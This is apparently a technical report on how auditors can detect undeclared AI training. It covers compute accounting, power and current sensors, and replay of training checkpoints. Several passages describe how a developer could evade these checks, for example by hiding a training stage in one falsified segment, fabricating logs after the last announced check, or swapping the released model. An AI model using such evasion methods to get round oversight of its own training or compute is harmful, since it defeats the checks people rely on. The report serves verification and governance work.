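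A team that finds a fault may have to restart training. In an earlier attempt at Open-1B, the gradient began to grow slowly at around 116 billion tokens because part of the attention code was returning zero gradients. Training that far would have taken about 9,100 GPU-hours on the same machines at the released run's speed, more than a quarter of the released run's total. Those hours could appear in the scheduler record despite contributing nothing to the final weights.

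### Learning the rules of a healthy run

Jiang and colleagues built a program called TrainCheck to detect silent faults. It learns rules from training programs that work correctly, then checks whether another program follows them.

First, TrainCheck records the function calls in a healthy program and the changes to its model and optimizer. It then looks for five general kinds of relationship, such as two values always being equal or one function always running inside another. Each possible relationship becomes a candidate rule, and TrainCheck collects cases where the rule held and where it failed.

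TrainCheck then looks for a condition that separates the cases where a rule held from those where it failed, and discards the rule if it finds none. The rule that would have caught the BLOOM fault is that a weight must have the same value on different GPUs. The program splits up most weights, so this rule failed 38 times in the recorded data for every time it held. But it always held when the two weights had the same name and the program had not split them, so TrainCheck kept the rule with that condition.

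The healthy examples can be small. TrainCheck learned the BLOOM rule from a run on two GPUs, and none of the examples in the evaluation used more than four GPUs or 100 steps.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real faults. It caught 18, each within one step of the fault taking effect. Checks for unusual values in the loss, accuracy or gradient caught only two, both in models that had stopped learning. In one of the faults TrainCheck missed, the software miscalculated the total number of steps and stopped early. An auditor could catch that by comparing the configuration with the last step in the log. The other missed fault affected only checkpoint saving.

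The researchers measured TrainCheck's false alarms on 63 programs with no known faults. The false-alarm rate was below 2% when TrainCheck had learned from five or six programs, and below 5% with two or three. Because TrainCheck checks many rules, even a low rate can produce a long list of warnings. In one faulty program, it reported 100 violations, of which 52 came from the real problem. Many of the others were easy to dismiss, such as a warning about a missing function that the model was never meant to use.

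TrainCheck has to monitor a program as it runs, so an auditor can't apply it to an old log. The developer could use it during training, where it usually adds less than 2% to the time per step, or the auditor could use it while replaying a few steps. The software is open source, and *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) recommends this kind of checking for large training systems. TrainCheck would not detect undeclared training that followed all the normal rules.

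### Setting tolerances and testing explanations

An auditor should decide how much disagreement to accept before comparing the records. After seeing a 4% discrepancy, it is too easy to decide that 5% is normal. Known-good runs give a better starting point:

| Quantity | Source | Normal variation |
|---|---|---|
| Step time, broad training | Raj and colleagues | 7% below to 2% above the median |
| Step time, long texts | Raj and colleagues | 1% below to 2% above |
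| Step time, first stage of fine-tuning | Raj and colleagues | 8% below to 8% above |
| Difference in training time between runs planned to match | Shen and Li | −0.3% to +1.4% |
| Loading and repeated work after failures | Lablup | 2.6% of training time |

The ranges for step times cover the middle 90% of logged steps, so about 580 of the 5,808 entries in Evon's broad training fell outside the range. In the last stage of fine-tuning, the slowest logged step took 60 seconds, compared with a median of 17.6. Single steps vary too much to be checked against the tolerance, so the auditor should apply it to medians or totals.

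These figures are examples, not universal limits. The best reference is a set of short runs with the developer's own software, hardware and settings. Shen and Li used timing tests of only 100 steps to plan their matched runs, so useful reference runs need not take much compute. The reference runs should include restarts if the real run had any.

If a discrepancy exceeds the tolerance, the auditor should ask the developer to explain it, then predict what another record would contain if the explanation were true. This should be a record that the developer did not use to come up with the explanation, preferably one that someone else controls.

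Suppose the scheduler record for a run on 480 GPUs contains 5,280 more GPU-hours than the log can account for, and the developer says that slow loading made 20 restarts take 33 minutes each. Those numbers add up to the missing hours, but the developer could have chosen them to fit. If the explanation is true, there should also be 20 gaps between the start of a job and its first logged step. During each gap, the storage system should have sent out a lot of data while the GPUs did little work. If the power readings show the GPUs working hard throughout, slow loading can't be the reason.

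The same method works for unexpected changes in the weights. If a developer blames weight decay for a 4% change in frozen weights, the auditor can divide each weight in the later checkpoint by its earlier value. Weight decay alone would shrink every weight by the same proportion, so the ratios should all be about 0.96, apart from rounding. Ordinary training would have increased some weights and reduced others, so widely varying ratios would rule out weight decay as the only cause.

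## Could undeclared training fit in the time the records leave unexplained?

Once an auditor has tested the innocent explanations, some machine time usually remains that no declared work accounts for. Compute accounting, the approach that Scher and Thiergart describe for data centres, turns this remainder into a limit on hidden training:

- unexplained compute = processor-hours available − processor-hours that verified declared work needed
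- tokens it could cover = unexplained processor-hours × 3,600 × tokens per second per processor

In the hypothetical 900-step run, 6.8 processor-hours remained unexplained after allowing for repeated steps. At the logged speed, that is enough time for at most about 96 more steps, or 7.6 million tokens, roughly a tenth of the declared training. Idle machines also leave time unexplained, so a large remainder shows only that the records cannot rule out hidden training.

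### Counting every machine

The subtraction fails if the list of machines is incomplete. Suppose a developer declares a cluster of 480 GPUs and accounts for all 345,600 GPU-hours it could supply in 30 days. If the developer has another 64 GPUs elsewhere, those could supply 46,080 more GPU-hours that the subtraction doesn't count.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. The auditor has to account for the use of every declared cluster and check that there are no undeclared clusters, either in known data centres or elsewhere. Each task could miss an amount of computing that seems harmless alone but matters when added to what the other misses. They suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each task at half the overall limit.

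Counting chips needs physical access but little new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors match each chip's unique identifier against a list, then use cameras to check that nobody adds or removes chips.

### How long should the declared work have taken?

The number of hours that the declared work needed is harder to establish, because it depends on how efficiently the software ran. Baker and colleagues put the range of utilisation at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. One of their methods uses this formula:

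processor-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The auditor assumes a high utilisation because too low a figure would attribute more hours to the declared work than it needed, and undeclared work could have filled the excess. But a high assumption makes honest developers with slow software look suspicious, because they cannot account for all their hours. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation that similar runs have reached in practice, and offering slow developers technical help to reach it.

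Recomputation causes a similar problem. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that a developer declares at 10²⁵ operations, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Both numbers are accurate. If the auditor allows for this much recomputation but none took place, 5 × 10²⁴ operations could have gone to something else. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens, four-fifths as many as Apertus used.

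The example is somewhat generous. Repeating all of the forward work once raises the total by a third, so an auditor should ask for a specific reason before accepting an increase of a half. The training code shows which calculations the program repeats. Baker and colleagues also consider capping the ratio of performed to declared operations. The strictest cap would ban recomputation, which they expect would make training substantially less efficient.

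Another approach is to show that some machines could not have taken part in a large run. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Large training runs exchange too much data to work well across the slow connections, so the auditor doesn't need to know how efficiently each group ran. But this would do little against runs small enough to fit inside one group, such as Open-1B's, which used 48 GPUs.

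### How ready is compute accounting?

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of each method and estimate how long it would take to prepare:

| Method | Feasibility | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |

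The estimate for compute accounting looks optimistic compared with the last row, because the subtraction requires a way to verify declared work. An auditor who wanted to verify that work by replay without exposing the developer's secrets would have to wait for a data centre that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches in their report need years of research first.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They expect that states could eventually build several independent layers of verification. Until research makes substantial progress, however, they think a determined violator could probably get around the layers based on chips and external sensors. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, though their effectiveness is uncertain.

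Both reports assume that the violator is a state with large resources. An auditor of one company may face a weaker opponent, but is often looking for a smaller violation. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips for several months, and an undeclared fine-tuning stage could be far smaller than that.

### Open-1B as an illustration

Nothing in Open-1B's records suggests undeclared training. The run is a good example because Donaghy and colleagues also timed ordinary software on the same machines, so an auditor can calculate how much undeclared training could have fit in the unexplained time.

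The run lasted 29.5 days, with 27.8 days of active training and 1.7 days of repairs. Standard PyTorch software, training the same design on the same six machines, processed 1.136 million tokens per second. At that speed, the machines would process about 167 billion tokens in 1.7 days, or 42% of the declared total. The real limit is lower if some of the machines were broken or switched off during repairs.

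The active days leave much more room for undeclared training. Ordinary software would have needed only about 4.1 of them to process the declared tokens. The other 23.7 would have been enough for another 2.3 trillion tokens, or nearly six more runs of the same size. The declared tokens, logged speed and scheduler hours would still be consistent, because the slow speed explains the hours. An auditor would notice the spare time only by checking whether the declared work had to take that long.

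The assumed speed therefore determines how much of the 33,984 GPU-hours in the calendar period the declared work accounts for:

| Assumed speed | Utilisation | GPU-hours accounted for | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released run | 4.0% | 31,200 | 92% |
| Same software with hashing off | 5.1% | 24,500 | 72% |
| Standard software on 48 GPUs | 26.6% | 4,700 | 14% |
| Standard software, if as efficient as on 8 GPUs | 40.5% | 3,100 | 9% |

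For most models, an auditor would have trouble choosing between these rows. Open-1B is easier because its training can be repeated exactly, and standard software produces different weights. If a replay reproduces the published weights, the auditor can rule out standard software as their source and measure the speed of the program that produced them.

Even an exact replay does not establish how long the original steps took, since a faster program might give identical results. Donaghy and colleagues expect that moving the hashing onto the GPUs will remove nearly all of the 6 seconds it takes per step. Over 80,957 steps, those seconds add up to 5.6 days, in which standard software could process about 550 billion tokens. To rule out undeclared training in that time, the auditor would need evidence of what the machines were doing during the run.

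### A second model or a short extra stage?

Most developers use faster software, so their declared training leaves less room for undeclared training. The largest Apertus model needed an estimated 5.76 million GPU-hours at 31% utilisation. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches around 50%. If Apertus could have reached that rate, the same work would have taken about 3.5 million GPU-hours, leaving 2.2 million for other work. Those hours could cover about 60% of a second run of the same size.

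A stage of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can be much smaller. Evon's reinforcement learning had a large effect on the model but took only 1.4% of the recorded GPU-hours. For a run the size of Apertus, a stage with the same share would take about 81,000 GPU-hours, a small part of the possible remainder. For Open-1B, it would take about 450 GPU-hours, and the 1.7 days outside active training contain 1,958.

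Evon's 1.4% share for reinforcement learning is small enough that an undeclared stage of that size could go unnoticed among ordinary losses. On the cluster that Lablup studied, loading after restarts and repeating lost work took 2.6% of training time. An auditor who accepted a 3% discrepancy without asking for details could not rule out such a stage. Evon is only one model, though, and its figure leaves out discarded runs and experiments. Other developers may spend a much larger share on reinforcement learning, which would make an undeclared stage easier to find.

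Compute accounting is therefore better at ruling out a second large model than at ruling out a short extra training stage. To look for a short stage, the auditor has to explain individual jobs and gaps, using the methods described earlier, and not just compare totals.

Future hardware might trace the computation behind a model directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that issues signed receipts. Each receipt would record which data went into a result and how many operations produced it. Following the receipts from the final weights back to the random starting weights would give the total computation, and might in principle show whether the developer used reinforcement learning.

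The auditor would no longer have to infer hidden training from unexplained hours. But nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. The receipts would also have to cover the computation used to produce the training data, because that computation could otherwise contribute to the model without being counted in the total.

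### What a power meter adds

Every operation uses energy, so an auditor can use readings from a meter on the power supply to set an upper limit on how much work the chips did. The auditor can install the meter outside the computers, where the developer's software cannot change its readings. The meter would be especially useful for gaps such as Open-1B's 1.7 days, because idle GPUs usually draw much less power than busy ones.

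A power meter is less informative while the GPUs are running declared work. Open-1B's GPUs drew about half their maximum power on average while performing about 4% of the arithmetic they were capable of. Power readings alone would not have shown how little of the GPUs' capacity the declared training used.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work an auditor couldn't rule out even with a perfect power meter. They assume the auditor has confirmed that the declared work ran in the declared number format. They measure hidden work as a fraction of the operations the chip could perform in that format at peak speed. Two limits on hidden work apply at once.

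The energy limit comes from uncertainty about how much energy the declared work used. On an NVIDIA A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. The auditor cannot tell from the meter where in this range the declared work fell, so has to accept a total based on the higher figure. If the declared work used less, the difference could have powered something else. The power the chip draws apart from computing is also uncertain, by 41 watts.

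The capacity limit is simpler. Hidden work must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

If *h* is the fraction of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, the measured values give:

- energy limit = (1.09*h* + 0.13) / 0.51
- capacity limit = 2 × (1 − *h*)

The 1.09 is the difference between the two costs of a declared operation, and the 0.13 is the 41 watts divided by the chip's peak speed. The 0.51 is the energy cost of the cheapest hidden operation, which uses 8-bit numbers. The 2 appears because the chip's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. The smaller limit applies:

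| Capacity used by declared work | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Hidden work not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

More declared work makes the energy total more uncertain but leaves less time for hidden work. The energy and time limits on hidden work are equal when declared work uses 42% of capacity, which is close to the utilisation of an efficient training run. At that point, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because the hidden operations are 8-bit, which the chip runs faster than the declared format.

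This worst case is pessimistic. It combines the lowest overhead with the lowest energy per operation for both declared and hidden work, and Kimpson and colleagues do not show that a real program could achieve all three together. The hidden operations that used the least energy multiplied zeros, which would not train anything. To test how much of the limit is real, they compared pairs of runs with the same declared operations and the same total energy, where one run in each pair did extra work, up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

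The auditor can lower the upper bound by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Auditor confirms the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Auditor re-runs the declared work at the clock speed the developer used | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two realistic examples | 0.071 |
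| The chip stays ready for work throughout, so its overhead is never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The condition on clock speed matters because a chip's voltage varies with its clock speed, which changes the energy each operation uses. If the auditor cannot observe the clock, re-running the work lowers the bound only to about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock is ready for use, so for now the lower figures describe what a better-equipped auditor might achieve.

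The step to 0.34 also depends on the auditor's chips using nearly the same energy as the developer's. Three other A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but the researchers did not test different types of chip. The gap might be larger between manufacturers, which could raise the bound to about 0.54. The step to 0.071 relies on measurements of one layer from a trained language model in two configurations, and other useful training might need less energy.

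All the measurements came from the built-in energy counters of single GPUs. A meter on a whole data centre would also count cooling and losses in the power supply, which would make the bound looser.

Even 5.9% is too high to exclude a stage like Evon's. A stage that takes 1.4% of the processor-hours and runs in the declared format can use at most 1.4% of the machines' capacity, which is less than a quarter of what the meter would leave unexplained. Dividing the run into shorter periods could help if the stage was concentrated in a few of them.

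### Recognising declared work from its current

Total energy measures how much work a chip did, and the pattern of its current over time may also show what kind of work it was. Scher and Thiergart suggest recording the patterns of permitted tasks while inspectors have temporary access to the machines, then watching for patterns that differ.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. A probe around the power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared activity was running a small language model for users, plus idle time, and any training counted as prohibited.

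The detector learned only from recordings of declared work and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of hidden training. According to Kimpson, earlier detectors that learned from labelled examples identified training with 97–98% accuracy, but sometimes caught less than half of it when it was disguised in a way the examples didn't cover.

The new detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a separate test on continuous recordings, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared use of the model. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

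It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the model was idle. The model was in active use for only 0.475 of those hours, so even with no false alarms in that time, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate during active use is 6.3 per hour.

These results apply most directly to periods when a developer says its machines were idle or serving users. A similar sensor might have helped during Open-1B's 1.7 days of repairs. It might not have helped during the 27.8 active days, when it would have had to distinguish undeclared training from declared training, which Kimpson did not test.

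False alarms would also add up across a cluster. At the observed idle rate of one per 8.35 hours, 1,958 idle GPU-hours would produce about 230 false alarms. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. An auditor could prioritize alarms that occurred on many GPUs at once, since a training run spread across the cluster would probably cause that pattern. The auditor would still have to rule out other shared causes, such as a system update.

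An alarm shows only that the work differed from the recordings. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran undeclared test programs, such as plain matrix multiplications, that neither trained nor used a model. In a small test, a detector based on recordings from a single day also wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared task on other days.

Mistakes in the recordings can cause false alarms or let hidden training go undetected. When Kimpson left out all idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of declared idle time, so the auditor would notice the problem. Accidentally including training was worse. With 18 windows of training among the 340 windows of declared work used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no extra false alarms to reveal the mistake.

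Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recordings and test the finished detector on known training, including training that looks similar to the declared work. In that experiment, the detector still caught ordinary training more than 99% of the time, so a test on ordinary training alone would not have exposed the fault.

The study used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, about a tenth the size of Open-1B. The disguises were fixed in advance, and a developer who could adjust them in response to the detector might evade it more often. Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs at once, which an auditor might need to do in a large data centre.

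## Can an auditor show that the logs and checkpoints came from the same computation?

Power and current readings can show how hard the machines worked, but not which model they produced. To check the model, an auditor can replay some of the training steps from a checkpoint. Making a log's totals agree with the scheduler record is much easier than inventing two checkpoints where the declared data and settings lead from the first to the second. Producing such a pair usually requires doing the training.

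### Replaying one segment

The developer first gives the auditor a hash of the log and of every checkpoint, so that the auditor can detect any later change. The auditor chooses a segment, the part of the run between two consecutive checkpoints, only after receiving these hashes.

Suppose the auditor picks steps 401 to 600 of the hypothetical 900-step run. The auditor would then:

1. Check that the checkpoints from steps 400 and 600 match their sealed hashes.
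2. Load the full checkpoint from step 400, including the optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the data position and the state of the random-number generator.
3. Rebuild the 200 batches from the training data and run the 200 steps.
4. Compare the loss and the size of the update at each step with the log.
5. Compare the final weights and optimizer state with the checkpoint from step 600.

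At the logged speed, this would take about 1 hour 47 minutes on the original eight processors.

The pattern of mismatches helps locate the problem. If the weights agree but the loss at step 530 does not, the training probably took place as declared and the log is wrong. If the weights disagree, the developer may have used different data or settings, added training, or never run the steps.

Ordinary hardware seldom reproduces the weights exactly, so the auditor needs a measure of how close they are. One useful measure is:

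relative error = distance from replayed to recorded final weights ÷ distance the replay moved from the start

If the replay moved the weights by 0.5 and ended 0.001 from the recorded checkpoint, the relative error is 0.002. If the developer had skipped the segment and saved the same weights twice, the error would be exactly 1, because the replay would end as far from the recorded checkpoint as it had moved.

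### Early schemes

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replay as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model, for instance after someone stole it. The developer saves the weights at intervals, along with a list of the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. The auditor begins by testing whether the initial weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own. These checks on the starting weights matter to anyone looking for undeclared training, which could have happened before the first recorded step.

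The auditor then measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and, for each pass through the data, replays the training that produced the largest moves. Each replay has to end within a set distance of the recorded weights. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof that passes these checks would take at least as much work as training. Later researchers forged proofs that passed with less work than honest training takes.

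Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of each run's settings, data and checkpoints. The chips save snapshots of the weights in their memory at random times, and the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to each snapshot. An inspector with a verified transcript could work out the total computation and the share of steps that used reinforcement learning.

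Shavit rejected re-running all of the training. It would take as much compute as the original, developers would not want to reveal their data and weights, and two repetitions of the same run would gradually diverge. The inspector would have to check a sample instead.

Proof-of-Training-Data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, uses the fact that a language model briefly fits text it has just seen unusually well. A checkpoint should therefore do better on the batches that the transcript places just before it. This test takes little compute and does not require repeating the training exactly. However, a model can fit all the declared text and still have trained on other data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) compared methods and found that this one could not reliably detect added data, which is the main concern in a search for undeclared training.

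### How many segments are enough?

If honest runs have recognisable statistics, an auditor might be able to spot a fabricated log without replaying any of the run. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested this on three kinds of small model, with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Two were classifiers, one for particle-physics data and one for pictures of cats and dogs. The third compressed images of handwritten digits and reconstructed them.

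In this scheme, the developer publishes the full recipe before training, then records 15 or 16 statistics at every step, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. The auditor trains a separate reference model with the same recipe to learn what the statistics look like in an honest run. The auditor also replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each.

Nguyen and colleagues imitated a forger by training models for only part of the declared run and filling in the rest of the record with statistics from the last genuine pass through the data, plus a little noise. They then tested three statistical detectors. Given a random fabricated run and a random honest one, each detector rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so no choice of threshold could have made any of them useful.

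One of the detectors did almost always recognise models trained on wrong labels, with a score of 0.98 for the physics classifier. But the forger's statistics looked real because they came from real training.

Replay caught most of these forgeries. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated, a randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − *s*. The forger escapes only if every one of the *k* chosen segments is genuine:

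chance of passing ≤ (1 − *s*)^*k*

The true chance is slightly lower than this limit, because the auditor never picks the same segment twice. With ten segments, the results were:

| Share fabricated | Limit on chance of passing | Measured pass rate, by model type |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% came from the picture classifier, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten segments the auditor chose was fabricated. This was expected in about 30% of runs but happened in 47%, apparently by chance. The other run is more worrying, because it passed even though the auditor chose a partly fabricated segment. The forger had computed the first 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and its relative error of 0.58 was within the model's tolerance of 0.65.

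The formula also gives the number of segments needed for a chosen detection rate. To catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated, the auditor needs 0.9^*k* to be at most 0.05:

*k* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

The auditor therefore has to replay 29 segments. If only 1% of the segments were fabricated, the same calculation would give 299.

The statistical part of SciCheck added little to these results. Replay alone did as well as the whole system on two model types and slightly better on the picture classifier, where the statistics caused false alarms. Yet the reference run accounted for most of the computation, which came to 1.5–2.3 times that of one training run. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. An auditor still needs some honest training to set the tolerance, but a few short segments might be enough.

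### When the developer sees the choices

The limit holds only if the developer has sealed the whole run before learning which segments the auditor will check. Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck to work one pass at a time, so that the developer could delete most checkpoints during training and store 5–17 times less data. But if the auditor announces its choices as training proceeds, and the developer knows there will be only ten, the developer can wait for the tenth and then fabricate the rest of the run without risk of a check.

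Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing each segment independently, with the same small probability, so that earlier choices would not help anyone predict later ones. The developer could instead keep everything until the end. For Open-1B, that meant roughly 13 terabytes of checkpoints, which is manageable for a model of that size but would be a burden for one a hundred times larger.

### A single false segment

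Replaying randomly chosen segments works poorly against a developer who falsifies only one. Open-1B's checkpoints divide its run into 810 segments. A developer could hide a long stage of extra training between two neighbouring checkpoints and then continue honestly from the altered weights. All the later segments would replay correctly, because each starts from the weights the previous one left. An auditor who replayed 29 random segments would have only a 3.6% chance of including the false one, and would have to replay 770 for a 95% chance.

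The auditor can improve these odds by choosing partly on evidence instead of entirely at random. If the hidden stage moved the weights unusually far, it would help to replay the largest changes first, as Jia and colleagues suggest, or to check whether any weight moved further than the learning rate allows. Neither method is certain to work, since fine-tuning at a low learning rate might move the weights less than the ordinary steps around it. The hidden stage would also have used machine time, which could appear as unexplained compute in the scheduler record.

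### Why the segments must join up

Suppose a developer trains one model as declared and seals its checkpoints, but releases another model that had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. Every segment of the declared run would pass a replay. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck, as they describe it, would miss this substitution because it checks segments separately.

The auditor has to connect the segments into a chain:

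- The starting weights must be random, as declared, or come from a known model.
- Each segment must begin with the same state in which the previous one ended.
- The last segment must end at the released model.

If the state at the end of one segment differs from the state at the start of the next, any amount of training could have taken place between them. Checking that the two states match takes little work, because the auditor only has to compare hashes. The hashes should cover the optimizer state as well as the weights, since altering the optimizer's running averages would change later updates.

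In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the developer seals a single sequence of states, so the file that ends one segment also starts the next. Auditors also check that the sequence begins with the agreed starting model and ends with the model the developer delivers.

The released file's hash may not match the final checkpoint's even if the developer has done nothing wrong, because developers often convert a finished model to another number format or merge the pieces from many GPUs, which changes the hash. The auditor can ask for the conversion program, run it on the final checkpoint and compare the output with the released file.

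### Can reported metrics point to the false steps?

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) studies a client that pays another company to fine-tune a language model. The company uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. At every step, the company reports the loss and the update size, and the client uses them to decide which steps to replay.

The researchers rank the steps by how unusual their reported numbers are. To check ten steps, they draw eight from the most unusual 15% and two from the rest. Unusual numbers make a step more likely to be replayed, but they do not count as evidence of cheating.

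In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and saved a checkpoint every five steps. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditing program replayed seven of its ten chosen steps without finding a problem, then rejected step 35. The logged update size was zero, but the replay produced about 0.085. The program stopped there, so it never reached step 51. In separate tests that targeted the other two altered steps, it rejected both. It also accepted an honest run.

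The program took about 145 seconds to check eight steps, 40% as long as the training. To reach those steps, it had to start from earlier checkpoints and replay 34 steps in total.

The ranking helped with one kind of cheating but not another. The researchers ran the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with five false steps, and repeated this with three random seeds for each kind of cheating:

| What was false | False steps among the most unusual 15% | Steps to check for a 90% chance of choosing a false one |
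|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high | 9 of 15 | 19 |
| Update skipped | 1 of 15 | 92, 33 and 92 |
| Either, with purely random choice | About 2 of 15 expected | 74 |

With altered learning rates, the auditor could check about a quarter as many steps. With skipped updates, the ranking was worse than random choice in two of the three runs, because most of the checks went to unusual but legitimate steps.

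Audit time also falls by a smaller percentage than the number of steps to check. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ranking reduced the number of steps from 37 to 12 (68%) when the learning rate was wrong, but audit time fell by 49%. When updates were skipped, the number of steps rose to 46 and audit time rose by 38%. The researchers calculated all these numbers from the known positions of the false steps, which a real auditor would not have.

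A dishonest company could also smooth its reports so that nothing stood out, so an auditor should always reserve some checks for randomly chosen steps. Distances between sealed checkpoints, which Jia and colleagues use for their ranking, are harder to disguise because the auditor calculates them from the weights.

### Making replay exact

A tolerance leaves room for cheating. For SciCheck's image classifier, the tolerance on relative error ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the auditor's reference run. At 0.84, the recorded weights could be wrong by most of the distance they moved during the segment and still pass. If replay were exact, the auditor could reject any difference.

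The main obstacle is that chips round as they add, and different chips add in different orders. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two answers for the sum of 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but each small difference changes the next update, so two runs diverge.

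Donaghy and colleagues distinguish repeating a result on the same machine from reproducing it on a different kind of machine. Many standard programs have a setting for the first, though it can slow them down. For Open-1B, the developers wanted the second, so that anyone with a suitable computer could check a step. They fixed four things:

- **Order of addition.** Every device adds the numbers in the same order, even if another order would be faster.
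- **Rounding.** Some chips can multiply and add with one rounding, while others round twice. The software always rounds twice.
- **Random numbers.** Each number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, not on how the device divides the work.
- **Data.** The order of the text does not depend on the number of GPUs, so a single device can rebuild every batch.

To replay a step on one device, the software does the work of each of the original 48 GPUs in turn, adds their gradients in the order the cluster used, and then updates the weights. Based on the step times, replaying a main-phase step on one H100 would take about 15 minutes, and replaying the whole run would take about two and a half years.

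The developers therefore propose to share the work. If 810 people each had an H100, each could replay one segment. Most segments would take about 26 hours, but those from the late phase, when the batch size was doubled, would take about 52. On a cluster like the original, 29 segments from the main phase would take less than a day.

The cost of exactness depends on how many kinds of machine have to agree:

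| Setting | Time compared with standard software |
|---|---|
| Open-1B's software on six machines, without hashing | 5.2 times |
| Open-1B's released run, with hashing at every step | 6.7 times |
| ReplayAudit, 7 billion parameters, 512-token texts | 1.13 times |
| ReplayAudit, 7 billion parameters, 1,024-token texts | 1.26 times |
| ReplayAudit, 7 billion parameters, 2,048-token texts | 1.50 times |

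Xia and colleagues' overhead of 13–50% is lower because their auditor uses the same type of GPU and the same software as the company. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the overhead was higher, at 18–79%. Almost all of it came from making the calculations repeatable, and hashing and saving added less than 1%. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched to the last bit.

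These figures come from fine-tuning a small set of added weights, so they do not show how much overhead exactness would add when a large cluster trains a whole model. Adding up gradients across many machines in a fixed order adds further overhead, and on Open-1B's six machines it took three and a half times as long as the standard version.

The narrower kind of exactness, which depends on using the same hardware, seems the better choice for an auditor who can get the same GPUs as the developer. Its disadvantage is that nobody can repeat the calculation once that hardware is obsolete.

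### Whom does the auditor have to trust?

Two systems from 2026 avoid some of the work of reproducing a computation exactly across different machines, but each depends on someone being honest or on some software being secure.

OVIG allows for small differences between machines. Su and colleagues designed it for customers who pay a company to adapt an existing model. Before the work starts, someone runs a short stretch of honest training on several types of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ. The experiments covered nine types from NVIDIA and one from AMD. These measurements set a boundary for later audits.

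After the company has sealed its records, a committee replays randomly chosen segments. For each segment, it uses the same batch to compute the gradient at the replayed weights and at the company's recorded weights, then compares the two gradients number by number. The differences must stay within the boundary at every level, from the smallest to the largest, so that a large change in a few weights cannot be hidden by averaging.

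With the boundary exactly as measured, at most 0.433% of honest steps failed. At that rate, an honest run facing 29 such checks would fail about 12% of the time, so Su and colleagues have good reason to use a boundary three times as wide in practice. With this wider boundary, no attack they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay inside it, even when segments were 2,000 steps long. They did not consider attacks on the optimizer state.

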